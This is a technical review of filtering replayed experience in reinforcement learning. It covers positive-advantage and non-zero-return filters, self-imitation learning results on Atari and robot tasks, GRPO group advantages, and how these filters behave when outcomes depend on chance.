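# Filtering Replayed Experience in Reinforcement Learning: Positive-Advantage and Non-Zero-Return Filters and Their Risks

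## How an agent learns from stored experience, and what the filters remove

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent can use each attempt at a task once and discard it, or store the attempt and train on it again. Storing attempts saves effort, but they come from earlier versions of the agent, and many may be failures. Some methods therefore train only on stored attempts that went better than expected, or on those that earned any reward at all. Such a filter can stop bad data from damaging the agent, but it can also leave the agent repeating the first approach that happened to work.

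### Return, value and advantage

An agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. For example, an agent at a junction in a maze might turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Turning left leads to a coin worth 1, turning right leads to a coin worth 3, and reaching either coin ends the attempt. A complete attempt is called a trajectory, or rollout, and each step in it is a transition.

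The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of the attempt. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a coin two steps further away counts for 0.81 times as much. The maze has no discount, so the return is 1 for a left turn and 3 for a right turn. The value estimate is the agent's estimate of the average return from a state under its current policy. At the junction it should be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but the agent has to learn this from experience and may get it wrong. The advantage is the return minus the value estimate. If the estimate is correct, the advantage is +1.6 for a right turn and −0.4 for a left turn, even though a left turn always earns a reward.

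The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or part of one). A complete answer is one trajectory, and the reward typically comes only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A replay buffer stores past experience, and training draws its batches from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard form, in which each entry holds a state, the action, the reward, the next state and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. Random draws from the buffer break up the correlation between consecutive steps, keep the agent practising situations it no longer meets, and reuse each hard-to-collect step in several updates. The agent collects new attempts with its current policy,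 adds them to the buffer, makes one or more updates on batches from the buffer, and repeats.

### The policy-gradient update

Write θ for the adjustable parameters of the policy, π(a|s) for the probability of action *a* in state *s*, A for the advantage and η for a small step size. The policy-gradient update for one action is

θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), gives the direction of parameter change that raises the action's log-probability fastest. The update moves the parameters in that direction when A is positive, making the action more likely, and in the opposite direction when A is negative.

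The effect of an update on the other actions matters just as much. A network usually holds a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so one action's probability can rise only if others fall. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent takes the first. With a weight of +1 and a step size of 1, the scores change by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, and the first action's probability rises to 0.68. With a weight of −1, the score changes reverse sign and the probability falls to 0.32. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) works through this for language models. A positive weight suppresses every alternative to the sampled token, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. A negative weight redistributes the lost probability among the alternatives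 in proportion to how likely they already were. The change in the sampled action's score is also proportional to one minus its probability, so it shrinks as a successful action nears certainty but stays large as a failed action becomes rare. This is one reason replayed failures can destabilise training.

Subtracting the value estimate doesn't change the average update on fresh data. In the maze, the expected change to the score for "left" is −0.32 times the step size, whether the weights are the advantages or the plain returns of 1 and 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general proof. The subtraction is useful because it lowers the variance of individual updates. The equivalence fails once a filter discards actions according to how they turned out, because the choice of baseline then determines which actions are kept. Suppose the maze agent keeps every turn that earned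 a reward and gives each a weight of 1. Both turns pass the filter and their updates cancel on average, so the agent never learns that right is better.

### Stale data and the importance ratio

The update assumes that the current policy chose the action, but replayed experience comes from an earlier or different policy and is called off-policy, or stale. The usual correction multiplies each update by the importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If an older version of the maze agent turned right half the time and the current one turns right 20% of the time, each stored right turn counts for 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and each stored left turn for 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The buffer therefore has to keep the old probabilities, as *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) notes. On fully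 fresh data the ratio is 1, and *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) points out that safeguards that work by limiting the ratio then do nothing.

For a whole trajectory, the ratios multiply. A hundred steps at 1.05 each give a weight of about 130, while a hundred at 0.95 give about 0.006. A few samples then dominate the gradient and most of the buffer contributes very little, a problem that *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as especially pronounced for language models. Many methods cap the ratio, or use only the ratio of the single step, and accept some bias to get steadier updates. A single-step ratio also corrects only part of the staleness, because the stored return still reflects what the old policy did after that step, and a stored advantage still reflects what the agent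 expected when it was recorded.

### Scoring an answer against its group

A value estimate for a language model normally requires a second network, often as large as the first. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

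A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Suppose one answer in eight is correct, with scores of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct answer gets about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, give the general form for a share *p* of correct answers: √((1−p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. A rare success therefore gets a large weight. With seven correct out of eight the figures swap, and the lone failure gets −2.65. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, produces +2.47 and −0.35 in the first case.)

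The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so a rule that keeps only the correct answers in a mixed group discards exactly half of the total weight, no matter how many answers are wrong. When all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy.

### Three filters and six transitions

A positive-advantage filter trains only on experience whose advantage is above zero. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh et al., 2018) applies this filter through the weight on each experience, replacing R − V, the return minus the value estimate, with max(R − V, 0). The agent therefore learns to repeat only past actions that did better than it now expects.

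A non-zero-return filter keeps only the attempts that earned some reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the filter keeps exactly the successes. In *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), which applies a version of this filter to fresh data, the agent skips an update when its rollouts contain no reward.

*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance filter" for a filter that drops a prompt when all the sampled answers to it received the same reward. If the rewards differ, the filter keeps all the answers, including the failures.

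The table applies all three filters to the same six stored transitions, each from a different attempt. The attempts are paired by starting point, and the zero-variance filter treats each pair as a group. All reward arrives at the end of an attempt and is not discounted, so the return from any step equals the reward for the whole attempt. The value estimates differ within pairs A and B because the two attempts in each had reached different states.

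| Transition | Start | Return | Value estimate | Advantage | Positive-advantage filter | Non-zero-return filter | Zero-variance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 2 | −1 | drop | keep | drop |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | keep | keep | drop |
| 3 | B | 0 | −1 | +1 | keep | drop | keep |
| 4 | B | −1 | 0 | −1 | drop | keep | keep |
| 5 | C | 3 | 1 | +2 | keep | keep | keep |
| 6 | C | 0 | 1 | −1 | drop | drop | keep |

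The filters treat each row differently. Transition 1 earned a reward of 1 where the agent expected 2, so it passes the non-zero-return filter but fails the positive-advantage filter. Transition 3 has a return of 0 where the agent expected −1, as when the agent draws a game it was about to lose, so it fails the non-zero-return filter but passes the positive-advantage filter. Transition 4 is a plain failure, but its return of −1 passes a literal non-zero test. One of Huang and Ontañón's tasks scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so their rule, read literally, would train on a loss and skip a draw. A test for a return above zero would better match their stated aim of learning from experience with positive rewards.

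The two filters disagree much less when rewards are only 0 or 1. If the value estimate lies strictly between 0 and 1, every success has a positive advantage and every failure a negative one, so the positive-advantage and non-zero-return filters keep the same attempts. Methods that use these filters may still weight the attempts differently. A success has a large advantage if the value estimate was low, whereas a method that simply imitates successes weights them all equally. The filters can also still disagree under GRPO. If all eight answers in a group are correct, each has a non-zero return but an advantage of zero, so only the non-zero-return filter keeps them.

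### Where a filter acts

A method can filter experience when storing it, when sampling it from the buffer, or when computing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) filters at storage, adding a generated program to the buffer only if its reward is above zero. This keeps rare successes available for replay and uses little memory. But the buffer holds no record of the failures, and it also stores programs that reached the right answer through incorrect steps.

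Oh and colleagues filter in the loss, so whether a transition passes can change as the agent improves. A transition with a stored return of 1 passes while the value estimate is 0.5, but not once the estimate reaches 1. Many transitions in a random batch would contribute nothing, so Oh and colleagues also filter at sampling, drawing each transition with a probability proportional to its positive advantage. Without a correction, a transition with twice the advantage of another has four times the influence, because it is drawn twice as often and weighted twice as heavily each time. Selection at sampling need not favour successes. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) ranks stored answers by the size of the advantage regardless of sign, so a surprising failure is as likely to be replayed as an equally surprising success. It limits staleness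 separately by evicting old entries.

The zero-variance filter in GRPO is a special case because the answers it drops already had zero weight. It changes the make-up of the batch by replacing prompts whose answers all have zero weight, which would otherwise take up more of the batch as training goes on. The method keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts that do change the policy. *ReNCE* (2026) repeats the test at every iteration, so a prompt that was too hard early on can return once the model sometimes solves it. It also permanently removes prompts that the model solves more than 80 per cent of the time.

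### Entropy, pass@k and the cost of a filter

Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices across actions. For one state it is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions. With natural logarithms, an even split between two actions gives 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. An agent with very low entropy nearly always takes the same action in a given state, so it rarely collects evidence about the others.

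For language models, a second measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Zhu and colleagues estimate it by drawing *n* answers to a problem, counting the *c* correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. One correct answer in eight gives a pass@4 of 0.5. Two models can swap rank as *k* increases. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent at any *k*, while one that solves each problem three times in ten scores 30 per cent on pass@1 and 94 per cent on pass@8. Neither pass@1 nor pass@8 measures how many different correct methods a model still uses.

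Both measures matter for filtering because a filter changes the balance between updates that make actions more likely and updates that make them less likely. An agent that trains only on its successes can make a bad action rarer only by making other actions more common, and those will be actions that have already worked, perhaps by luck or because of a faulty reward. But a filter can also remove updates that would harm the agent, such as a penalty for an old mistake it no longer makes or an update based on a poor value estimate. How useful a filter is in a given setting depends on which harmful updates it removes and what the agent then fails to learn.

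## Self-imitation learning on Atari games and control tasks

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first reward comes from picking up a key and the next from opening a door with it. Oh and colleagues noticed that a standard agent often picked up the key in the best of its recent episodes, yet never learned to do so reliably. They therefore trained the agent repeatedly on the few attempts that had worked. Once the agent can fetch the key every time, it takes its random actions near the door instead of near the start, so it is much more likely to open the door. For this reason, they presented self-imitation learning as an indirect way to explore. They also warned that repeating past successes can hurt when small nearby rewards distract the agent from larger ones further off.

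### What the agent stores and how it trains

Self-imitation learning is added to an existing algorithm, which on Atari was advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C trains a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) on fresh experience only. Sixteen copies of the game run in parallel for five steps each, producing 80 transitions for each update. A2C also gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its policy entropy high.

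When an episode ends, the agent computes the discounted return R from each step and stores the state, the action and R in a buffer, whether the episode succeeded or failed. The buffer holds 100,000 transitions, 1/500 of the 50 million steps in a full training run. Earlier Atari work typically treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode, but Oh and colleagues waited until the game was over, so R includes rewards from later lives.

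Each replayed transition contributes two losses. Writing (x)+ for the larger of x and 0, they are:

policy loss = −log π(a|s) · (R − V(s))+

value loss = ½ · ((R − V(s))+)²

The agent minimises the policy loss plus 0.01 times the value loss. Suppose the stored return is 1 and the agent now expects 0.2. The policy loss raises the log-probability of the stored action with a weight of 0.8, and the value loss moves the estimate from 0.2 towards 1. If the stored return is 0 instead, both losses are zero, so the transition changes nothing.

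The Atari agent samples transitions in proportion to (R − V)+ raised to the power 0.6 and partly corrects for the uneven sampling. A transition with twice the advantage of another therefore has 2.6 to 2.9 times its influence, compared with four times under strictly proportional sampling without correction. After each update on fresh experience, the agent makes four replay updates of 512 transitions each, or about 26 replayed transitions for every fresh one.

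The replay update contains no importance ratio. Suppose an earlier policy reached the key through an action to which it gave a probability of 0.2, and the current policy gives the same action a probability of 0.01. The ratio is 0.05, so importance weighting would shrink the update to a twentieth of its size just when the agent is forgetting something useful. The self-imitation update keeps its full size, but it no longer estimates how to raise the current policy's average return, so the method needs another justification.

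### The link to lower-bound Q-learning

Oh and colleagues found that justification in Q-learning. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy. Q\* is the Q-value under the best possible policy. The derivation, which assumes that the agent also earns an entropy bonus with weight α, has five steps.

1. No policy does better than the best one. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows any older policy, its average return cannot exceed Q\*(s, a).
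2. **If the environment is deterministic**, a single observed return R cannot exceed Q\*(s, a) either, because the agent could earn R again by repeating the same actions. Where outcomes depend on chance this step fails, since a lucky return can be higher than the best achievable average.
3. A stored R above the current estimate Q(s, a) therefore means that the estimate is too low. A stored R below it is uninformative, because the old policy may simply have played badly afterwards. The loss ½ · ((R − Q(s, a))+)² corrects the estimate upwards and never downwards.
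4. With an entropy bonus, Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s). Substituting this into the loss gives the gradient −(α ∇log π(a|s) + ∇V(s)) · (R − Q(s, a))+.
5. The part containing ∇log π trains the policy, and the part containing ∇V trains the value estimate. As α approaches zero, Q(s, a) approaches V(s), and the two parts take the form of the two self-imitation losses.

The method can do without an importance ratio because the bound holds whichever policy produced R. The derivation doesn't determine how to balance the two losses, however. In step 4 the policy part has weight α, which then goes to zero, whereas the Atari agent gives the policy loss a hundred times the weight of the value loss. A lower bound on the value of one action also gives the agent no information about actions it has never tried. For example, an agent can correctly learn that going left is worth at least 1 without ever discovering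 a reward of 10 to the right.

### Replay raises the value estimate, and fresh experience can lower it

Suppose the value estimate for a state is 1, and the buffer holds three visits to that state with returns of 3, 1 and 0. An ordinary value loss would pull the estimate towards their average, 4/3. The clipped loss is zero for the returns of 1 and 0, so it pulls the estimate towards 3. Replay alone would therefore push each state's estimate up to the best return stored for that state. The A2C update on fresh experience uses an unclipped value loss, which pulls the estimate up or down towards what the current policy earns.

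Together, the two updates turn imitation off and on as the agent's performance changes. When the agent reliably earns 3, the value estimate is close to 3 and the stored success carries almost no weight. If the agent later loses the skill, its new returns lower the estimate, and the success passes the filter again if it is still in the buffer. But replay can raise the estimate faster than the policy improves, in which case the success drops out of training before the agent has learned from it. The advantages of new attempts are then also too low, because A2C computes them from the same inflated estimate. The small weight on the value loss limits both effects.

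### Results on Atari games

Oh and colleagues compared three agents on 49 Atari games: plain A2C, A2C with self-imitation, and a variant that used the same prioritised buffer but an importance-weighted update from an earlier algorithm, ACER. On a scale where 100% is a human expert's score, the median score was 138.7% with self-imitation, 96.1% for plain A2C and 46.8% for the importance-weighted variant. Self-imitation beat the human score on 29 games, and plain A2C did so on 23. Self-imitation outscored plain A2C on 35 games, including 11 of the 14 that researchers then classed as hard to explore.

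| Game | Plain A2C | Importance-weighted replay | Self-imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 6 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 31 | 32 |
| Q\*bert | 17,605 | 657 | 104,976 |
| Enduro | 0 | 3,113 | 1,205 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| James Bond | 399 | 598 | 311 |
| Demon Attack | 18,331 | 4,778 | 10,141 |
| Star Gunner | 57,372 | 1,108 | 31,309 |

The importance-weighted variant had a poor median and was unstable on many games, though it did well on a few, such as *Enduro*. The poor median fits the argument for leaving the importance ratio out, and Oh and colleagues suggest the same explanation. But ACER also computes its value targets differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the ratio's effect.

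A separate experiment compared self-imitation with agents that earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Self-imitation scored best on six of seven hard games, including *Montezuma's Revenge* (2,500, against 273 for the strongest rival) and *Private Eye* (8,684, against 200). In the 49-game comparison, it scored only 1,100 and 661 on these two games. The listed settings for the two experiments differ only in how strongly they correct for uneven sampling, so either that setting mattered a great deal on the hardest games or the results varied widely between runs. All the rival agents date from 2018 or earlier.

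### Control tasks with delayed rewards

Oh and colleagues also added self-imitation to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. They tested it on six simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, where the agent receives some reward at every step. Self-imitation helped on three of them: Swimmer, Walker2d and Ant. They suspected that the frequent rewards left self-imitation little room to help, because an agent that gets constant feedback rarely has an episode far better than its usual ones. So they delayed the rewards, giving the agent the accumulated sum every 20 steps. PPO then did worse both with and without self-imitation, but the gap in favor of self-imitation grew.

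That benefit disappears with much longer delays. Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018), in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*, ran the published self-imitation code on tasks that give the whole reward at the end of episodes lasting up to 1,000 steps.

| Task | Oh et al., reward at every step | Oh et al., reward at the end | Plain PPO, reward at the end | Gangwani et al., reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
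| Walker | 3,973 | 257 | 252 | 2,996 |
| Humanoid | 3,610 | 530 | 532 | 3,602 |
| Hopper | 1,983 | 563 | 354 | 2,618 |
| Swimmer | 120 | 17 | 21 | 173 |

When the reward comes at the end of an episode, a step passes the filter because the episode went well, whether or not that action helped. Discounting makes this worse by giving the early steps of a long, successful episode almost no weight. At the usual factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value, but one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

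Gangwani and colleagues use stored successes differently. Their agent keeps its ten highest-scoring episodes and trains a second network to distinguish the steps in those episodes from its current ones. The agent then earns a reward for each new step that resembles the stored ones, so it gets feedback at every step instead of one score at the end of an episode. The filter still decides which episodes the agent imitates, but the policy update uses new actions. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the older method was tested with the best settings for each task, while Gangwani and colleagues used the same settings for every task. That difference favoured the older method, so it can't explain why the newer one scored higher.

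### When early success holds the agent back

The clearest failure in the original work comes from a small gridworld. In the basic version, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and collect a treasure. Plain A2C was stuck for a long time on a policy that only opened the door, while an agent with self-imitation learned the whole sequence faster than one with an exploration bonus. In a second version, Oh and colleagues placed two apples, worth 1 each, near the starting point and gave the agent 50 steps to collect everything. Many agents then learned to collect only the apples, and self-imitation alone did not reliably correct this.

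Only the agent with both self-imitation and the exploration bonus consistently found the best policy. The bonus was β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the scale, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. It drew the agent away from the apples often enough that it sometimes reached the treasure, and self-imitation then trained the agent to repeat those rare episodes.

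The agent failed on *Venture* for a simpler reason. It never received a positive reward during training, so its buffer contained no success to imitate. One of the exploration-bonus agents scored 1,400 on the same game because its bonus rewarded visits to new states before it had found any game reward.

On *James Bond* and *Star Gunner*, self-imitation often learned faster at first and then got stuck on a poor policy. Its final score on *Star Gunner* was little more than half that of plain A2C. Oh and colleagues found that making fewer replay updates per iteration, or reducing the weight of self-imitation later in training, fixed this and even improved performance on these games. The published scores don't include these fixes because they come from the single setting that worked best overall. The same filter could therefore help or harm, depending on how heavily and for how long the agent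 trained on the experience that passed it.

### Two goals and a team of agents

Gangwani and colleagues built a maze to study the trap directly. A region near the start gives 1 point for every step the agent spends there, and a region on the far side of a wall gives 10. Eight self-imitating agents, trained independently, found the nearer region first, filled their buffers with episodes that ended there, and stayed. Eight plain PPO agents did much the same, so self-imitation did not create the trap in this maze. But it did not help the agents escape, and each stored episode further reinforced staying.

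The solution was to train the eight agents as a team. Each agent follows its own gradient and those of its teammates, giving more weight to teammates that behave as it does. A second term pushes the agents apart, so they visit different states and take different actions. It measures their difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is larger when two agents are easier to tell apart by their behaviour. The push fades during training. With this change, the team covered more of the maze and several agents reached the better region.

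The same team of agents did well on three simulated robots that earned a reward for forward speed only after travelling a certain distance. Independent self-imitating agents struggled on these tasks because of the episodes they stored. The hopping robot also earned a small bonus for not falling over, and every stored episode showed it standing still or leaning while collecting that bonus. The team averaged 1,949 on this task, against 1,477 for a method that rewards novelty. It also scored higher on the other two robots, with 769 against −286 and 208 against −4. These averages cover only three runs.

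Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance*, reproduced the trap in a larger grid maze. An apple is worth 2 and a treasure 10, and collecting either ends the episode. PPO with self-imitation settled on the apple, as did plain PPO and A2C. PPO with an exploration bonus reached the treasure, but its learning was less stable.

The positive-advantage filter would keep an episode in which the agent found the treasure. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that always takes the apple has an expected return of about 2, so a stored episode with the treasure would have an advantage of about 8 and would be sampled often. The problem arises before filtering, because once imitation has taught the agent to take the apple, it hardly ever goes anywhere else, and the buffer never receives an episode with the treasure.

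Wang and colleagues therefore loosened the imitation. Their agents incur a penalty only if the places they visit in a new episode are too far from those visited in the stored episodes, so they can still choose different actions along the way. The buffer can also hold episodes that earned nothing, such as one that stopped partway along a promising route. As in the earlier team method, several agents train side by side, and a separate update pushes them towards different regions. In a maze where a simulated swimmer could earn 200 at one goal or 500 at another, this method reached the better goal almost every time within 200 rounds of training. PPO, with or without self-imitation, often earned less.

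### Testing the filters by name

*Enhanced Generalization through Prioritization and Diversity in Self-Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Andres, Zha and Del Ser, 2023) compared several ways of choosing what to replay, including a positive-advantage filter and a non-zero-return filter, both meant to avoid unwanted updates. The main tests used two MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent explores a grid of rooms whose layout changes each episode. One task had twelve rooms in a row, and the other had a hidden key and a blocked door. The buffer already favoured episodes with high returns or wide exploration. The non-zero-return filter then limited replay to episodes that had reached the goal, or drew from the whole buffer if there were none.

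Filtering generally led to faster learning than sampling from the buffer at random. The non-zero-return filter started learning earlier but got stuck in local optima, policies that no small change improves. A larger replay batch sped up early learning but made the best policy harder to reach. Andres and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity, as the agent fits to a small part of its experience.

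They then added BeBold, an exploration bonus that acts only on fresh experience. The same filter now reached the best policy, in about 10% fewer steps than random replay with the same bonus. This agrees with the apple gridworld result, although each result comes from only three runs. In MiniGrid, the filter didn't need to change as long as something else kept bringing in new experience.

Keeping varied episodes in the buffer also helped, but not on every task. In *Ninja*, a platform game with 200 training levels, the agent barely beat random play until Andres and colleagues reserved buffer space for at least one episode from every level. It then learned a nearly optimal policy. Without such a rule, episodes from levels that happen to yield higher returns can displace the rest. The rule brought no improvement on the blocked-door task.

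### When a high return is not a success

Many robot tasks give small shaping rewards for partial progress, such as moving closer to an object. These rewards can cause a filter that selects by return to favor worse episodes. Suppose a robot receives 1 point per step for staying near its target and 100 for finishing, which ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, finishing at step 50 returns 150 and finishing at step 140 returns 240, so a buffer of high-return episodes would keep the slower one.

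In *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning*, Jia and Chen (2026) measured this effect on 30 tasks, using PPO as the base algorithm. Their version of the original method kept the five highest-return episodes for each starting arrangement. It raised success rates and sped up learning on 15 MiniGrid tasks, where reward is sparse. It was much weaker on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, which have shaping rewards. A large part of its positive advantage there went to slow or failed episodes that had collected plenty of shaping reward.

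Their own method keeps the five fastest successes instead, and fills any empty places with high-return episodes. It retains the clipped term (R − V)+, so the positive-advantage filter still applies to everything in the buffer. The agent also sees its best completion time so far and gets more reward for finishing close to it. On the robot-arm tasks, the method succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% without the extra weight on faster episodes.

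Jia and Chen changed both the reward and the buffer from the original method, so they also tested an agent with the time targets but no replay. It did well in normal training but deteriorated sharply when they added noise to the gradients, allowed larger updates or switched off the shaping rewards at random. The full method held up much better, which suggests that replaying fast successes keeps the agent from forgetting them. Because the buffer selects for speed, it will tend to discard slower, safer or smoother ways of doing the task, even if a robot also needs them. Jia and Chen name this as a limitation.

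### How much to imitate

In *Match or Replay*, Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal (2026) built self-imitation into PPO in two forms and varied its strength. For tasks with frequent rewards, the agent stores only its single best episode. It trains on fresh steps, but in some batches it favours those whose states resemble states in that episode. For tasks with sparse rewards, the agent keeps its ten best episodes and sometimes replays a whole one as if the current policy had just produced it. Both forms select by the return of the whole episode and drop the positive-advantage test, so if a step in a stored successful episode now looks worse than expected, PPO makes that action less likely.

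The first form did better than PPO and the original self-imitation method across ten MuJoCo tasks, and the second did better on a set of mazes. In both cases, the agent learned most when it used imitation in 10 to 30% of its training batches or episodes. Greedier imitation generally led to worse policies, except on easy tasks. Chaudhary and colleagues also tried the original method in Animal-AI, a set of partially visible 3D arenas where the agent earns a single reward for reaching a goal. They had to replace the full state with recent observations, and the adapted method did worse than plain PPO.

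Yamani, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition as Reinforcement*, used selection to decide how the agent acts rather than what it trains on. Whenever an episode beats the agent's previous record, the agent repeats the same sequence of actions for the next few episodes. The starting position varies slightly, so each repeat produces new data, and all of it enters the buffer whether or not the repeat succeeds. They added this to two standard control algorithms: SAC, which rewards policy entropy, and TD3, which trains a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. Each combination beat its base algorithm on six of eight simulated tasks. Three repeats gave the largest average gain, about 11% in the area under the learning curve, and more repeats gave smaller gains.

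The same experiments included the original self-imitation method as a baseline. Combined with SAC, it was competitive on some tasks but fell below plain SAC on others. Yamani and colleagues attribute this to imitating mediocre episodes before the agent has explored enough, and *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports a related collapse of policy entropy in language-model agents. On a physical gripper that had to move a cube sideways without dropping it, self-imitation with TD3 improved quickly at first but then levelled off, and plain TD3 soon overtook it.

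## Filters in environments where outcomes depend on chance

Self-imitation learning treats a stored return as proof that an action is worth at least that much, but this is true only if the same actions always lead to the same result. Where outcomes depend on chance, a return above expectation may come from a good choice or from luck, and a filter that tests one return at a time can't distinguish them. Two simple gambles show that the problem remains even when the agent has an accurate value estimate and trains only on fresh data.

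### A jackpot and a disaster

In each gamble, the agent chooses once between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and a risky action. In the jackpot gamble, the risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. In the disaster gamble, it gives 2 with probability 0.95 and −30 otherwise, for an average of 0.4. The agent should therefore choose the safe action in both gambles.

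Let *p* be the probability that the policy takes the risky action. In the jackpot gamble, the accurate value estimate is V = 1 − 0.5p. Suppose the agent uses a positive-advantage filter and weights each experience by its advantage, as in self-imitation learning. The three possible outcomes then have these weights:

- The safe action has an advantage of 1 − V = 0.5p every time.
- A jackpot has an advantage of 10 − V = 9 + 0.5p, but happens 5% of the time, so it contributes 0.45 + 0.025p on average.
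- A losing gamble has a negative advantage, so its weight is zero.

The policy moves towards the action with the larger average weight. At p = 0.5, that weight is about 0.46 for gambling and 0.25 for playing safe, so the agent learns to gamble more often. The two weights are equal when 0.45 + 0.025p = 0.5p, at p ≈ 0.95. The agent gambles more when p is below that point and less when p is above it, so the policy settles there and earns about 0.53 per round. The full update also counts the losing gambles, which lowers the average weight of gambling to 0.5 − V. This is always 0.5 below the weight of the safe action, so the agent learns to play safe.

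In the disaster gamble, V = 1 − 0.6p. The safe action has a weight of 0.6p. The risky action wins 2 with probability 0.95, and each win has an advantage of 1 + 0.6p. The agent never trains on the loss of 30, so the risky action's average weight is 0.95 + 0.57p. This is larger than the safe action's weight at every value of *p*, so the policy moves entirely to the risky action and the average return falls from 1 to 0.4. The value estimate correctly falls as well, but this only increases the advantage of the next win.

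Self-imitation agents also make full updates on fresh experience, which move the policy toward the better action. If the full and filtered updates have equal weight, the agent learns to choose the safe action in the jackpot gamble but still learns to choose the risky one in the disaster gamble. Sampling by advantage makes the problem worse because it gives jackpots even more influence. With the sampling rule that Oh and colleagues used on Atari, filtered updates alone would move the policy until it always gambled.

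### The weights matter as well as the filter

Suppose the agent keeps the same filter but gives a weight of 1 to every experience that passes. In the jackpot gamble, the safe action passes every time and the risky one 5% of the time. In the disaster gamble, the safe action also passes every time, but the risky one passes 95% of the time. The agent learns to play safe in both, though slowly in the disaster gamble. The table compares this rule with others, including filters that keep only returns above zero.

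| What the agent trains on | Weight | Jackpot gamble | Disaster gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Advantage | Safe | Safe |
| Positive advantages | Advantage | Risky about 95% of the time | Risky |
| Positive advantages | 1 | Safe | Safe |
| Returns above zero | Return | Safe | Risky |
| Returns above zero | 1 | Safe | Safe |

Weighting by return works in the jackpot gamble because episodes with a return of 0 would have had no weight anyway, so filtering them out changes nothing. In the disaster gamble, the same filter removes the loss that makes the risky action a bad choice.

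Equal weights don't work in general because they favour the action that most often beats expectations, which may not be the one with the highest average. If the safe action in the disaster gamble instead gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, its average is still 1, but it beats the value estimate only half the time, while the risky action does so 95% of the time. An agent with equal weights now learns the risky action.

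The positive-advantage filter works better when rewards are 0 or 1. If an action succeeds with probability Q, its average weight is Q(1 − V). Since V is the same for every action in a given state, the action with the higher success rate always has the larger weight. Chance alone therefore doesn't cause errors here. The errors in the two gambles arise because wins and losses differ in size, and the filter removes the large losses or the many small ones that offset the wins.

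### Imitating success

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a more general result for tasks that end in success or failure. Suppose the agent collects attempts with its current policy, keeps the successes and imitates them exactly. Its new probability for each action is the old one multiplied by Q/V, the action's success rate divided by the average success rate in that state. Actions with above-average success rates become more likely, and the overall success rate never falls, even when outcomes depend on chance.

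Imitating only successful episodes can improve a policy very little. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the agent starts by choosing each half the time. After one round of imitation, it chooses the better action with probability 0.505, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, closing 1% of the gap to the best policy. The relative gain in each state is at least the variance of the actions' success rates divided by their squared mean, so imitation achieves little when the choice of action hardly affects the outcome.

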